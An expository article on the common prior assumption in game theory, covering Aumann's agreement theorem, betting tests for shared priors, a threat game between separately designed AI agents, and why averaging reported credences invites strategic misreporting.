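# Agreeing on a common prior when agents have reason to misreport their beliefs

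## What a common prior is and why agents may lack one

A *common prior* is one set of starting probabilities that several agents all use, and know each other to use, before they take a body of evidence into account. Most economic models of people with different information assume a common prior. Real agents often lack one, which can harm them. For example, two parties who assign different probabilities to a threat being serious can end up in a conflict that both would have avoided had they agreed on one number. They could settle on a number beforehand, but each usually gains if the number favors it, so each has a reason to misreport what it believes. Economics, statistics and social choice theory (the study of how to combine individual judgments into a collective one) all bear on how to design a procedure that yields a shared probability despite this incentive.

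### Beliefs, evidence and games

An agent's *credence* in a claim is the probability the agent assigns to it. For example, a buyer who thinks a used machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty has a credence of 0.5 that it is sound. An agent's *prior* is the set of credences it holds before considering a given body of evidence. The buyer's 0.5 is part of the buyer's prior relative to an inspection report the buyer has not yet read.

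*Updating* means replacing the prior with the probability conditional on the evidence, which statisticians call the *posterior*. Suppose the inspector passes 90% of sound machines and 30% of faulty ones, and this machine passes. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.3}=0.75.$$

A second buyer who started at 0.25 and read the same report would arrive at 0.5. The two buyers would still differ even though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

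A fact is *common knowledge* between two agents if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The inspector's result becomes common knowledge if the inspector reads it aloud with the buyer and seller in the room. If the inspector mails each of them a letter instead, both may know the result without either being sure that the other does.

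The seller has run the machine for years and knows whether it is sound. Game theorists call a player's private information their *type*; here the seller's type is "sound" or "faulty". A *Bayesian game* consists of players, their possible actions and types, payoffs that depend on both, and probabilities over the types. In this example, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or rejects it. The machine is worth 10 to the buyer if it is sound, 2 if it is faulty, and nothing to the seller in either case.

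A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a plan for each player, stating what each type does, such that no type of any player could expect more by doing something else. Write $\tau_i$ for player $i$'s type, $\tau_{-i}$ for the other players' types, $s$ for the plans and $V_i$ for $i$'s payoff. Then for every player, every type and every alternative action $a$,

$$\sum_{\tau_{-i}} V_i\big(s_i(\tau_i),s_{-i}(\tau_{-i});\tau\big)\,P(\tau_{-i}\mid\tau_i)\;\ge\;\sum_{\tau_{-i}} V_i\big(a,s_{-i}(\tau_{-i});\tau\big)\,P(\tau_{-i}\mid\tau_i).$$

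If the machine is sound with probability 0.5, it is worth $2+8\times 0.5=6$ to the buyer on average. In one equilibrium, the seller asks 6 whether or not the machine is sound, and the buyer accepts any price up to 6.

The common prior is the $P$ in that formula. It has no subscript because every player's condition uses the same one. Suppose the seller assumes that the buyer starts from 0.5, but the buyer starts from 0.25 and will pay at most 4. The seller asks 6, the buyer refuses, and they miss a sale at 3 that would have helped both. The definition still works with a separate $P_i$ for each player, but then the seller has to know the buyer's $P_i$ to predict what the buyer will do. The equilibrium concept therefore assumes that the players know something about each other's starting beliefs.

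### Must rational agents share a prior?

The economist John Harsanyi built this framework in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players* (1967). For most of the work, he assumed that the players' beliefs are "consistent", meaning that they are all conditional probabilities derived from one basic distribution. In Part III (1968), he extended the theory to inconsistent games but advised analysts to use a consistent model unless they had a special reason not to.

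In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1987) stated the assumption formally. Each player $i$ has a prior $p^i$ over all possible states of the world, and $p^1=p^2=\dots=p^n$. Players can still end up with different credences, as when the seller is certain about the machine and the buyer is not, but these differences come from differences in information. Aumann's abstract allows "information" to be read broadly enough to include experience. The assumption reflects a view that Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, credits to Harsanyi, that people who have always received precisely the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. On this view, if two people's probabilities differ and neither has made a mistake, they must have received different information.

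In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, the economist Stephen Morris (1995) asks why economists let utilities differ between people but not probabilities. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, the standard one in economics, each person's utility function and probability function are both derived from that person's own preferences. In his lecture slides *Trade and Information*, Morris (2009) describes the common prior as a meaningful assumption that the usual economic notion of rationality does not imply.

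One defence of assuming a common prior is that without it a modeller could explain anything by picking the right beliefs. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, answers that a modeller can do the same by picking the right preferences. Even if the assumption is convenient for modellers, that is no reason to think that two actual agents have the same prior.

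Faruk Gul's objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) is more basic, because it concerns what a prior is supposed to be. If the players held these beliefs at some earlier time, before they learned their types, then the prior is a real belief, but nothing guarantees that the players' early beliefs matched. If there was no such time, the model merely encodes what each player believes now, what each believes about the other's beliefs, and so on. The possible worlds other than the actual one are then "fictitious constructs", as Lipman (2003) puts it, and a prior over them is not a belief anyone holds, so it is hard to say what sharing it would mean.

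Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. If agents with the same information have the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin seems right to point out that the first premise is already the common prior assumption, so the derivation will not persuade anyone who doubted it.

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, have a better answer to the worry about meaning. They read a common prior as a fact about present beliefs: there is no aspect of belief on which the agents commonly know that they differ. They illustrate this with an example of Gul's. One agent knows whether it is raining. The other puts rain at either 0.4 or 0.5, and the first agent, who can't tell which, finds the two equally likely. Now consider a payment that depends on the weather and on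 the second agent's credence:

| | Second agent's credence is 0.4 | Second agent's credence is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.22 |
| No rain | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The first agent expects to gain 0.11 from the bet whether or not it rains. The second expects to gain 0.12 whichever of the two credences it holds. Both agents know all this, so their beliefs cannot come from a common prior. The common prior assumption now has a meaning, but whether it holds for a particular pair of agents remains open.

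Even if reason singles out one correct prior, there is a practical difficulty, which Hédoin illustrates with two players, Ann and Bob. Suppose there are good criteria for choosing a prior, such as simplicity. What Ann should expect Bob to do depends on Bob's prior, so the criteria help her predict his actions only if she believes he uses them too. For anyone designing agents, then, the sceptics have the stronger case. Two agents can't count on sharing a prior just because both are rational, so they would have to agree on one.

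### Aumann's agreement theorem

The 1976 paper also contains the best-known consequence of the assumption. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event $A$ are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if they rest on different information.

To prove this, let $C$ be the smallest event that is common knowledge. The first person's information divides $C$ into cells, the situations that this person can tell apart. The first person's posterior for $A$ must be the same number $q_1$ in every cell, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. $p(A\mid C)$ is a weighted average of the posteriors in these cells, so it equals $q_1$. The same argument for the second person gives $p(A\mid C)=q_2$. Both equations use the same prior $p$, so $q_1=q_2$. If the two people have different priors, this last step fails and their posteriors can differ.

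Aumann noticed that this might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree openly about probabilities. But such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, which would explain the disagreement even if they shared a prior.

Another way out comes from the philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, who finds four assumptions in the proof that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. The two people must have common knowledge that

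- some particular distribution is the one they both start from;
- both update by conditioning that distribution on their evidence;
- whoever knows something also knows that they know it;
- both update only on true propositions.

The theorem can fail if any one of these conditions is weakened. Lederman's first counterexample has two agents, Evens and Odds, and six states, numbered 1 to 6. The actual state is 1. Evens always starts from equal probabilities and learns which pair (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6) contains the true state, so Evens always assigns probability 1/2 to an even number. Odds learns only whether the state lies in 1–3 or in 4–6. In states 1–3, Odds also starts from equal probabilities, and so assigns 1/3 to an even number. In states 4–6, Odds would have started with 4/9 on state 5 and 1/9 on each of the others, and so would again have assigned $\tfrac{2/9}{6/9}=1/3$ to an even number.

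So it is common knowledge that Evens says 1/2 and Odds says 1/3, although in the actual state they have the same prior. This happens because Odds can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 Evens couldn't rule out state 4, where Odds would have had the other prior. A useful definition of a common prior therefore includes the words "and know each other to use", since two agents whose priors merely happen to match can't rely on the match.

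Agents with different priors can disagree openly and bet on their disagreement. In an example from Morris's slides, Alice receives a signal about which of two equally likely states holds. Alice thinks the signal is right with probability 3/4, and Bob thinks 2/3. Bob will pay Alice 24 dollars if her prediction is correct, and Alice will pay Bob 60 if it is wrong. Given their own beliefs, Alice expects to gain 3 dollars and Bob expects to gain 4 (the slides print 2, an arithmetic error).

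Small differences between priors have less effect on credences. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman, 2007) shows how to pick out one matched pair of priors for any two agents. If the expectations of some quantity under that pair differ by $\varepsilon$, then the agents' own expectations, once they are common knowledge, also differ by exactly $\varepsilon$. Aumann's theorem is the case $\varepsilon=0$. A small difference in credence can still change a decision. For example, a buyer with credence 0.49 values the machine at 5.92 and turns down a price of 6.

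### The prior selection problem

In 2020 Jesse Clifton described how this problem arises for AI systems and called it the *prior selection problem*. Several *principals* (people or organisations) each build an agent and deploy it to act on their behalf. The agents will have private information about their payoffs, their capabilities or whether they are really committed to a threat. To play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium as usually defined, they need a common prior over that information. But their principals built them separately, so by default the agents will start from different priors and will not know each other's. This can happen even if the principals have agreed on what a fair outcome would be.

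Experience may not give agents a common prior, because it is hard to learn another agent's private information by watching that agent. Two agents are also unlikely to share a prior by chance. Hellman proves that, outside one special class of models, the belief systems with a common prior are "nowhere dense" among all possible ones, which roughly means that slight changes in either agent's beliefs are enough to destroy the common prior. Nor could the agents establish that they share a prior by asking each other about their beliefs. Morris summarises a theorem of Lipman's as showing that a common prior has no implications at any finite level of beliefs about beliefs.

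Principals who could coordinate on everything could avoid this problem by building one agent together. The problem arises when they can coordinate on only a small part of the design, such as how their agents should form credences in the most dangerous encounters.

A natural objection to selecting a prior is that people can't choose what to believe. A buyer can't decide to believe the machine is sound just because that would make the sale go smoothly, and changing a credence without new evidence looks like self-deception.

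The reply is that evidence and logic often leave many priors reasonable, especially for an agent with limited computing power whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. Whoever decides how to build and train the agent picks one of these priors, knowingly or not. A designer who considers the other side's agent when picking is not deceiving anyone. Hanson (2006) offers some support by arguing that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. If this also holds for designed agents, two agents that both know their priors are arbitrary design choices have less reason to keep them.

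The reply covers only choices within the reasonable range. A principal who has strong evidence for 0.9 but agrees to 0.3 sends out an agent to act on a number the principal thinks is wrong. The agent could still act on 0.3 for one encounter without believing it, but then the difficulty is getting it to keep to the agreement.

### Proper losses

Choosing among reasonable credences requires a standard for how well a credence fits what happens. A *loss* measures this fit as a number that depends on the stated credence $q$ and the outcome $x$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower loss is better. Two widely used losses are the logarithmic loss, which is $-\ln q$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it does not, and the quadratic loss, or Brier score, which is $(q-x)^2$.

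A loss is *proper* if its expected value is lowest when the stated credence equals the true probability $p$. For the Brier score the expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is plainly smallest at $q=p$. For the logarithmic loss it is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, whose derivative is zero at the same point. As a check, let the true probability be 0.3. The last column gives the plain distance $|q-x|$ for comparison.

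| Stated credence | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

The first two losses are lowest when the agent states its true credence. The distance is not proper, although it looks like an equally sensible measure of error. It keeps falling as the stated credence drops, so an agent that wanted to minimise it would state 0.

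An agent that wants only a low score under a proper loss does best to report its actual credence. The buyer of the machine also wants a lower price, and a lower shared credence would reduce the price, so the buyer has a reason to understate its credence.

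## Checking whether differing priors will cause a conflict

Many agents with different priors will never be harmed by the difference. Designing a shared procedure for setting a prior takes effort, and the number it produces can favor one side, so principals should first check whether they need the procedure. The check is easiest to explain with a small game between an agent that makes a threat and one that receives it.

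### The threat game

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) describes two agents called Threatener and Target. Threatener demands some resources and threatens serious harm if Target refuses. Some Threateners, which Clifton calls *commitment types*, have bound themselves to follow through, and the rest are bluffing. Threatener knows which type it is, but Target does not.

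Clifton leaves the payoffs as symbols. Let them be:

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target concedes | −20 | +20 |
| Target refuses a bluff | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses a commitment type, which carries out the threat | −100 | −50 |

Let $p$ be Target's credence that it faces a commitment type. If Target refuses, it loses 100 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is $-100p$. Conceding gives it −20 for certain. Target therefore concedes when $-20>-100p$, which means when $p$ exceeds its *threshold* of $20/100=0.2$. At exactly 0.2 Target is indifferent, and we can assume it refuses.

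A commitment type gains 20 if Target concedes and loses 50 if Target refuses, so it threatens only if it expects a concession. It knows its own type but must guess the prior that Target will apply. Let $p_{Ta}$ be Target's credence and $p_{Th}$ be Threatener's guess at that credence. A Threatener that assumes Target shares its prior will guess the number it would have used in Target's place.

Bluffers lose nothing by threatening, so suppose they threaten whenever commitment types do. The threat is then not evidence of either type, so hearing it doesn't change Target's prior credence about which type it faces.

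Threatener carries out a threat when a commitment type expects a concession and Target refuses. This happens when

$$p_{Ta}\;\le\;\frac{V_{Ta}(\text{concede})}{V_{Ta}(\text{carried out})}\;<\;p_{Th},$$

where $V_{Ta}$ is Target's payoff. Both payoffs are negative, and the fraction here is $-20/-100=0.2$.

Suppose that Target's credence is 0.15 and Threatener guesses that it is 0.35. Threatener expects Target to compare −20 with −35 and concede, but Target actually compares −20 with −15 and refuses. If Threatener is a commitment type, Target then loses 100 and Threatener loses 50. If both had used 0.15, a commitment type would have made no threat, and if both had used 0.35, Target would have conceded. Any other common value also prevents the conflict, because the conflict occurs only when Threatener's guess is above 0.2 and Target's credence is not.

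The size of the difference matters less than where it falls. These are the results for a commitment type:

| Target's credence | Threatener's guess | Result | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.35 | Conflict | −100 | −50 |
| 0.19 | 0.21 | Conflict | −100 | −50 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | Concession | −20 | +20 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | No threat | 0 | 0 |

A difference in credences does harm only if the threshold lies between them and Threatener's is the higher one. This is why a gap of 0.02 leads to disaster in the second row, while a gap of 0.65 is harmless in the third. In the last row, the threshold lies between the credences but Threatener's is the lower one, so Threatener merely misses a concession it could have had. Principals who know the payoffs can compute the threshold and check whether their agents' credences might fall on opposite sides of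 it. If they are confident that both will be above 0.5, they don't need to fix anything.

Two complications make this check less reassuring. First, Threatener may be unsure of Target's credence. If it thinks Target will concede with probability $q$, a commitment type expects $20q-50(1-q)$ from threatening, which is positive when $q>5/7$, or about 0.71. A Threatener that is 80% sure of a concession will therefore threaten, even though it expects a 20% chance of conflict.

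Threatener may also be able to choose how much to demand. If Target loses $d$ instead of 20 by conceding, the threshold is $d/100$. A Threatener that guesses Target's credence is 0.35 will want to demand almost 35, but a Target whose credence is 0.15 will refuse any demand of 15 or more. Almost any overestimate of Target's credence can then lead to conflict. The check works best when the stakes are fixed in advance, as they are here.

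### The common value as a prize

Any common value avoids the conflict, but the agents prefer different ones. At 0.2 or below, a commitment type makes no threat and both agents get 0. Above 0.2, Target pays Threatener 20, even if Threatener is bluffing. Raising the common value from 0.19 to 0.21 therefore moves 20 from Target to Threatener, and raising it further to 0.90 has no additional effect on the payoffs.

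Target wants a common value below the threshold and Threatener wants one above it, so both have a reason to misreport their credences if the procedure averages them. Target may not want to take part at all. At a credence of 0.15, it expects −15 if it refuses and −20 if the common value makes it concede, so the procedure also has to give it a reason to join.

Sharing a prior is also not enough to rule out conflict. Suppose that both agents use 0.35 but Target's policy is to refuse every threat. Commitment types then do best not to threaten. Any threat therefore comes from a bluffer and Target is right to refuse it, so this is an equilibrium too. If Target plays this equilibrium while Threatener expects the one in which Target concedes, a commitment type will make a threat and carry it out.

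Clifton treats this as a separate difficulty, the *equilibrium selection problem*. The post's proposal deals with it by fixing the agents' actions along with the credence. Target concedes and Threatener commits to the threat if and only if the shared credence is above the threshold. The claim that any shared credence prevents conflict depends on both agents following that rule.

### The betting test

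The threshold check requires knowing the payoffs of a particular encounter, but a general test of whether agents have a common prior requires only their beliefs. The bet on rain in the previous section was an example of this test.

A bet here specifies a payment to each agent in each possible state, with the payments in every state adding up to zero. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) states that agents lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet from which every agent expects to gain, whatever its private information.

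This doesn't work in the threat game if the bet is on whether Threatener is a commitment type, because Threatener knows its own type. A bluffer would never buy a ticket that pays only if Threatener is committed, so the bet can't look good to every type of Threatener.

The bet has to be about something that neither agent knows. Suppose that a third principal has built another agent in the same way that Threatener was built. Target's credence that this agent is committed is 0.15, and Threatener's is 0.35. Threatener buys a ticket from Target for 0.25 that pays 1 if the agent turns out to be committed. Threatener expects to gain $0.35-0.25=0.10$, and Target expects to gain $0.25-0.15=0.10$. Since neither agent's private information bears on the ticket, both expect to gain in every state, and so they have no common prior. If they had the same credence, one would expect to lose whatever the other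 expected to gain.

Samet's proof is geometric. An agent's beliefs depend on its private information, and the priors it could have started from are the weighted averages of the beliefs it could hold. A common prior is a point in every agent's set of possible priors. When two such sets don't overlap, a flat boundary fits between them, and the numbers that describe the boundary are the payments in the bet. If there is a single claim and neither agent has private information about it, the two sets are the points 0.15 and 0.35, and any price between them can serve as the boundary.

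*No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) traces the theorem to Morris's 1991 thesis, a version of which appeared as *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (1994), and to an earlier argument by Nau and McCardle that implied it. *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors* (Feinberg, 2000) presents it as the converse of Aumann's theorem. Under a technical condition, agents that cannot agree to disagree must have beliefs that fit a common prior. The calculation is also practical when there are finitely many states. *Computing a Common Prior* (E.-Nagy and Pintér) shows that the number of steps needed to find either a common prior or a bet grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

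Morris's version of the theorem uses a weaker kind of bet, in which no agent ever expects to lose and at least one agent sometimes expects to gain. Such a bet exists exactly when the agents have no common prior that gives every type of every agent a positive probability. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér (2025) argue that the difference between the two versions is larger than it looks, and the threat game supports their argument.

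Suppose there is no third agent to bet on, and Threatener is certain Target's credence is 0.35 when it is really 0.15. No bet looks good to both agents in every state. A prior that gives zero probability to Target's actual credence fits everything either agent might believe, so by Samet's definition they have a common prior. But Threatener could offer to pay Target 1 if Target's credence is 0.15. Threatener is sure it won't have to pay, so it expects to lose nothing, while Target expects to gain 1. Principals should therefore look for this weaker kind of bet, where one agent expects to gain and the other expects to lose nothing, because a confident mistake about the other side's credence is what leads to conflict here.

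With infinitely many states, searching for a shared distribution can't replace searching for a bet. Hellman and Pintér construct two examples in which the agents' sets of possible priors have the same intersection, but only one example allows a bet of the weaker kind.

Neither version measures how much harm a difference will do. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines a distance from having a common prior that limits how much all the agents can expect to gain from a bet, relative to its largest payment. But small gains from betting don't imply small losses elsewhere. At credences of 0.19 and 0.21, a ticket priced at 0.20 gives each agent an expected gain of only 0.01, but the same difference can make Target lose 100 in the threat game.

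Whether the agents actually bet is also an unreliable sign of whether they share a prior. Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, show that agents with different priors will still not make speculative trades if their rationality is common knowledge. So a lack of trade doesn't establish that they share a prior. Actual bets can mislead too. A Target with a credence of 0.35 would sell the ticket at 0.25, losing 0.10 on average, if the sale convinced Threatener that its credence was below 0.2. The test is more useful as a calculation for someone who already knows the agents' beliefs.

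### Conflict between agents that share a prior

A common prior removes one of several causes of conflict. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the others in the case of war. War destroys value, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In one example from the paper, two states are dividing 100 dollars. Either can start a war that costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each expects 30 dollars from fighting, so both prefer any split between 31–69 and 69–31.

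If each state is instead certain that it would win, each expects 80 from fighting, so no split satisfies both. In general, their expectations total more than 100 when the probabilities they assign to their own victories add up to more than 1.4. As in the threat game, disagreement does harm only above a threshold.

Fearon accepts Harsanyi's view that rational agents disagree only when they have different information, so rational states that disagree about their chances in a war could find a settlement by sharing what they know. Fearon attributes disagreement between analysts who have the same information to bounded rationality, meaning a limited ability to reason through a complex problem, and sets it aside. Such disagreement is a serious possibility between agents built by different principals, and sharing information may not resolve it.

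Even when states agree about their chances of winning a war, one may not know how much the other wants to avoid it. A larger demand then gains it more if the other accepts, but also makes war more likely. Fearon proves that under broad conditions the best demand carries some risk of war.

In the threat game, a threat can also be carried out even when the agents share every prior and make no mistakes. Let both agents use 0.35 for the chance that Threatener is committed. Suppose that some Targets lose 20 by conceding and others lose 50, that only Target knows which kind it is, and that both agents put the chance of the first kind at 0.8. The first kind has a threshold of 0.2 and concedes, while the second has a threshold of 0.5 and refuses. A commitment type expects $20\times0.8-50\times0.2=6$ from threatening, so it threatens. The probability that Threatener is committed and Target refuses,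 so that the threat is carried out, is $0.35\times0.2=0.07$.

Target could try to prevent this by announcing how much it would lose, but a Target that would lose only 20 has an incentive to claim that it would lose 50. Fearon shows that the state making the demand does not change it in response to the other side's announcement, if announcements don't directly affect payoffs and the demanding state does not randomise.

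In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

Fearon's other example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to Japan's better intelligence and its knowledge of its own army, rather than to differing priors. Agreeing on a prior beforehand would not have given Russia that knowledge, and Russia had no reason to believe what Japan said about it.

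The remaining cause is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it. For example, a declining state may attack a rising rival because the rival can't credibly promise to be moderate once it is stronger, even if the two agree on every probability involved. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that scholars have focused too much on information and too little on commitment, partly because private information often explains long wars poorly. To the extent that Powell is right, a shared credence would prevent fewer conflicts.

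### Agreement between agents with different priors

Agents can also cooperate without a common prior, even when each is very optimistic. In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz studies two players dividing a dollar that loses value each round they fail to agree. In each round, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. The players may disagree about who will propose in later rounds, and each knows what the other believes.

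Suppose two players have two rounds to split a dollar, a dollar next round is worth $0.70 now, and each is certain of being the proposer next round. Whoever proposes in the last round can take everything, so each player insists on at least $0.70 now. Their demands add up to at least $1.40, so they don't agree in the first round.

If the players have four rounds instead, and each is certain of making all the remaining proposals, they would fail to agree in round three for the same reason as before. In round two, both know that disagreeing means waiting until round four, when a whole dollar is worth only $0.7^2=0.49$ in round-two terms. The round-two proposer therefore offers 0.49 and keeps 0.51. In round one, each player expects to be that proposer, and 0.51 next round is worth about 0.36 now. The two claims add up to about 0.71, less than the dollar available, so the players agree at once.

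Each player's optimism limits how much the other can hope to gain. Yildiz proves that players agree immediately if they will stay optimistic enough for long enough and won't revise their beliefs much in that time. The result can fail if the deadline is near, if players are optimistic about what they could get by walking away, or if they expect to learn as they go. In a later paper, Yildiz shows that optimists may delay agreement because each is waiting for events to persuade the other.

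The result also depends on the players knowing each other's beliefs. In one of Yildiz's counterexamples, the first player is sure of making every proposal and thinks the second player probably believes this too. In fact, the second player expects to propose next round. As before, a dollar next round is worth $0.70 now, so the second player won't accept less than $0.21 today. If the first player thinks the chance that the second player shares its belief is above 0.79, its best proposal is to demand the whole dollar, and the second player refuses. Threatener takes the same gamble when it is 80% sure of a concession.

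In the threat game, the difference between the priors is harmful because Threatener doesn't know about it. If a commitment type knew that Target's credence was 0.15, it would make no threat, even if it thought 0.35 was more reasonable. Principals could therefore prevent the conflict by making their agents' priors known to each other, even if the priors still differed. But Threatener can't learn Target's prior just by asking, since a Target with a credence of 0.35 would also answer 0.15.

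## Why averaging reported credences fails

If neither agent can trust the other's answer, the principals might still hope that averaging the two reports would cancel out the distortions. Each agent would report a credence, and both would act on the average. Averaging is the simplest *pooling rule*, a formula that turns several agents' reported credences into one. Statisticians call averaging the linear pool.

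### Averaging in the threat game

Suppose again that Target's credence that it faces a commitment type is 0.15 and Threatener's is 0.35. Honest reports average 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so Target concedes and loses 20. Target can avoid this by reporting 0, which lowers the average to 0.175. But Threatener can report 1, and then the average is at least 0.5 whatever Target reports.

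| Target's report | Threatener's report | Adopted credence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Concession |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.175 | No threat |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Concession |

Threatener doesn't have to report 1, because any report above 0.4 keeps the average above 0.2 even if Target reports 0. The equilibria are therefore all the pairs of reports in which Threatener's is above 0.4, and Target concedes in every one of them. Threatener can guarantee this concession without knowing anything about Target's beliefs.

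Threatener can force a concession by reporting 1 if the threshold $t$ is below 0.5, the average of the two most extreme reports. Otherwise, Target can prevent one by reporting 0. The outcome therefore depends on $t$ and not on what either agent believes. Even if both agents are 99% sure that Threatener is bluffing, Target still concedes when $t$ is 0.2. Nor can anyone infer Threatener's type from the average, because a bluffer gains as much from a concession as a commitment type does and so has the same reason to report 1.

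The procedure still prevents the threat from being carried out, since any common value does that if both agents act on it. But the principals could have got the same result without asking anyone, by fixing the credence at 0.5.

Unequal weights don't help. If Threatener's report has weight $w$ and Target's has weight $1-w$, the extreme reports average to $w$, so Threatener wins whenever the threshold is below $w$. For Target to win at a threshold of 0.2, its report needs at least 80% of the weight. If the principals know the threshold, choosing the weights means choosing the winner, so they would probably argue about the weights instead.

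Misreporting hurts Target more if Threatener can choose how much to demand after seeing the adopted credence. If Target loses $d$ by conceding, the threshold for conceding is $d/100$. With honest reports, the adopted credence is 0.25 and Threatener can demand almost 25. But Threatener now wants the average as high as possible and Target wants it as low as possible, so Threatener reports 1 and Target reports 0. The adopted credence is then 0.5, and Threatener can demand almost 50.

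### Agents who want the same outcome

Target and Threatener misreport because they want opposite things. But *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) shows that agents also misreport when they have the same goal and disagree only about the facts.

In their example, two agents jointly invest one unit of wealth. There are two possible states of the world. The agents put a share $x$ into an asset that pays only in state 1 and the rest into an asset that pays only in state 2, and the two assets cost the same. Both agents want the group to end up richer, and both value a final wealth of $z$ at $\ln z$, which makes them averse to risk. If the group adopts credence $q$ in state 1, it chooses $x$ to maximise

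$$q\ln x+(1-q)\ln(1-x).$$

This is the negative of the expected logarithmic loss from stating $x$ when the true probability is $q$. Logarithmic loss is proper, so the best choice is $x=q$, and the group invests a share equal to its adopted credence.

An agent whose own credence is $p$ values this investment at $p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, which is highest when the adopted credence $q$ equals $p$. A proper loss would make the agent report honestly if it applied to the agent's own report, but here it applies to the average, so the agent picks whatever report moves the average to $p$.

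Call the agents $a$ and $b$, with credences $p_a$ and $p_b$ and reports $r_a$ and $r_b$. Agent $a$ wants $(r_a+r_b)/2=p_a$, so its best response is

$$r_a=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } 2p_a-r_b<0,\\ 2p_a-r_b & \text{if } 0\le 2p_a-r_b\le 1,\\ 1 & \text{if } 2p_a-r_b>1,\end{cases}$$

and the same formula holds for $b$ with the letters exchanged.

Let $p_a=0.15$ and $p_b=0.35$, and suppose that $b$ starts by reporting honestly. Agent $a$ would like to report $0.30-0.35=-0.05$, but the lowest possible report is 0, so it reports 0. The average is now 0.175, which is too low for $b$, so $b$ raises its report to $0.70-0=0.70$. Agent $a$ would now like to report $-0.40$, but again can only report 0. Neither agent can improve on its report, and the adopted credence is 0.35.

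Agent $b$ gets exactly the credence it wanted, and $a$ has no influence on the result, which would be the same if $a$'s credence were 0.01 or 0.34. Relative to honest reports from both agents, $b$'s misreport raises the expected logarithmic loss from 0.45 to 0.52 when calculated with $a$'s credence, and lowers it from 0.67 to 0.65 when calculated with $b$'s.

The group adopts agent $b$'s credence because it is closer to 0.5. When $a$ reports 0, $b$ can set the average anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If both credences are above 0.5, the group adopts the lower one for the same reason. If they are on opposite sides, such as 0.15 and 0.90, the agents report 0 and 1 and the group adopts 0.5, which neither believes. In every case, the adopted credence is the median of $p_a$, $p_b$ and 0.5.

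Chambers and colleagues extend this to $n$ agents. With two states and logarithmic utility, the adopted credence is the median of $2n-1$ numbers, namely the agents' $n$ credences and the fixed points

$$\frac1n,\ \frac2n,\ \dots,\ \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The fixed points appear because agents report 1 if their credence is above the adopted one and 0 if it is below. If $k$ of the $n$ agents report 1 and the rest report 0, the average is $k/n$.

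Suppose five agents have credences of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35. If they all reported honestly, the average would be 0.134. In equilibrium, the last agent reports 1 and the others report 0, so the group adopts 0.2, which is higher than the credences of four of the five agents. The group can even adopt a lone dissenter's exact credence. If two agents have a credence of 0.1 and a third has 0.3, the first two report 0, the third reports 0.9, and the group adopts 0.3.

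These results assume that the agents know each other's credences and that none of them changes its own credence on learning the others'. The first assumption is awkward here, because agents that knew each other's priors could already avoid the conflict in the threat game. But to find its best response, an agent only needs a good guess at the others' average report, which it could get from experience.

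### The link to betting

The equilibrium reports also describe how people would bet at a racetrack. In *parimutuel* betting, all the money goes into one pool, and those who backed the winner share it in proportion to their bets. If a horse with 35% of the money wins, each dollar bet on it pays $1/0.35$, or about 2.86 dollars. A horse's share of the money therefore acts as the price of a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the horse wins.

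Chambers and colleagues prove that averaging with logarithmic utility has the same equilibria as a parimutuel market in which each agent has $1/n$ of the money and maximises its expected winnings. An agent's report corresponds to how it splits its money among the states, and the adopted credence corresponds to the market price.

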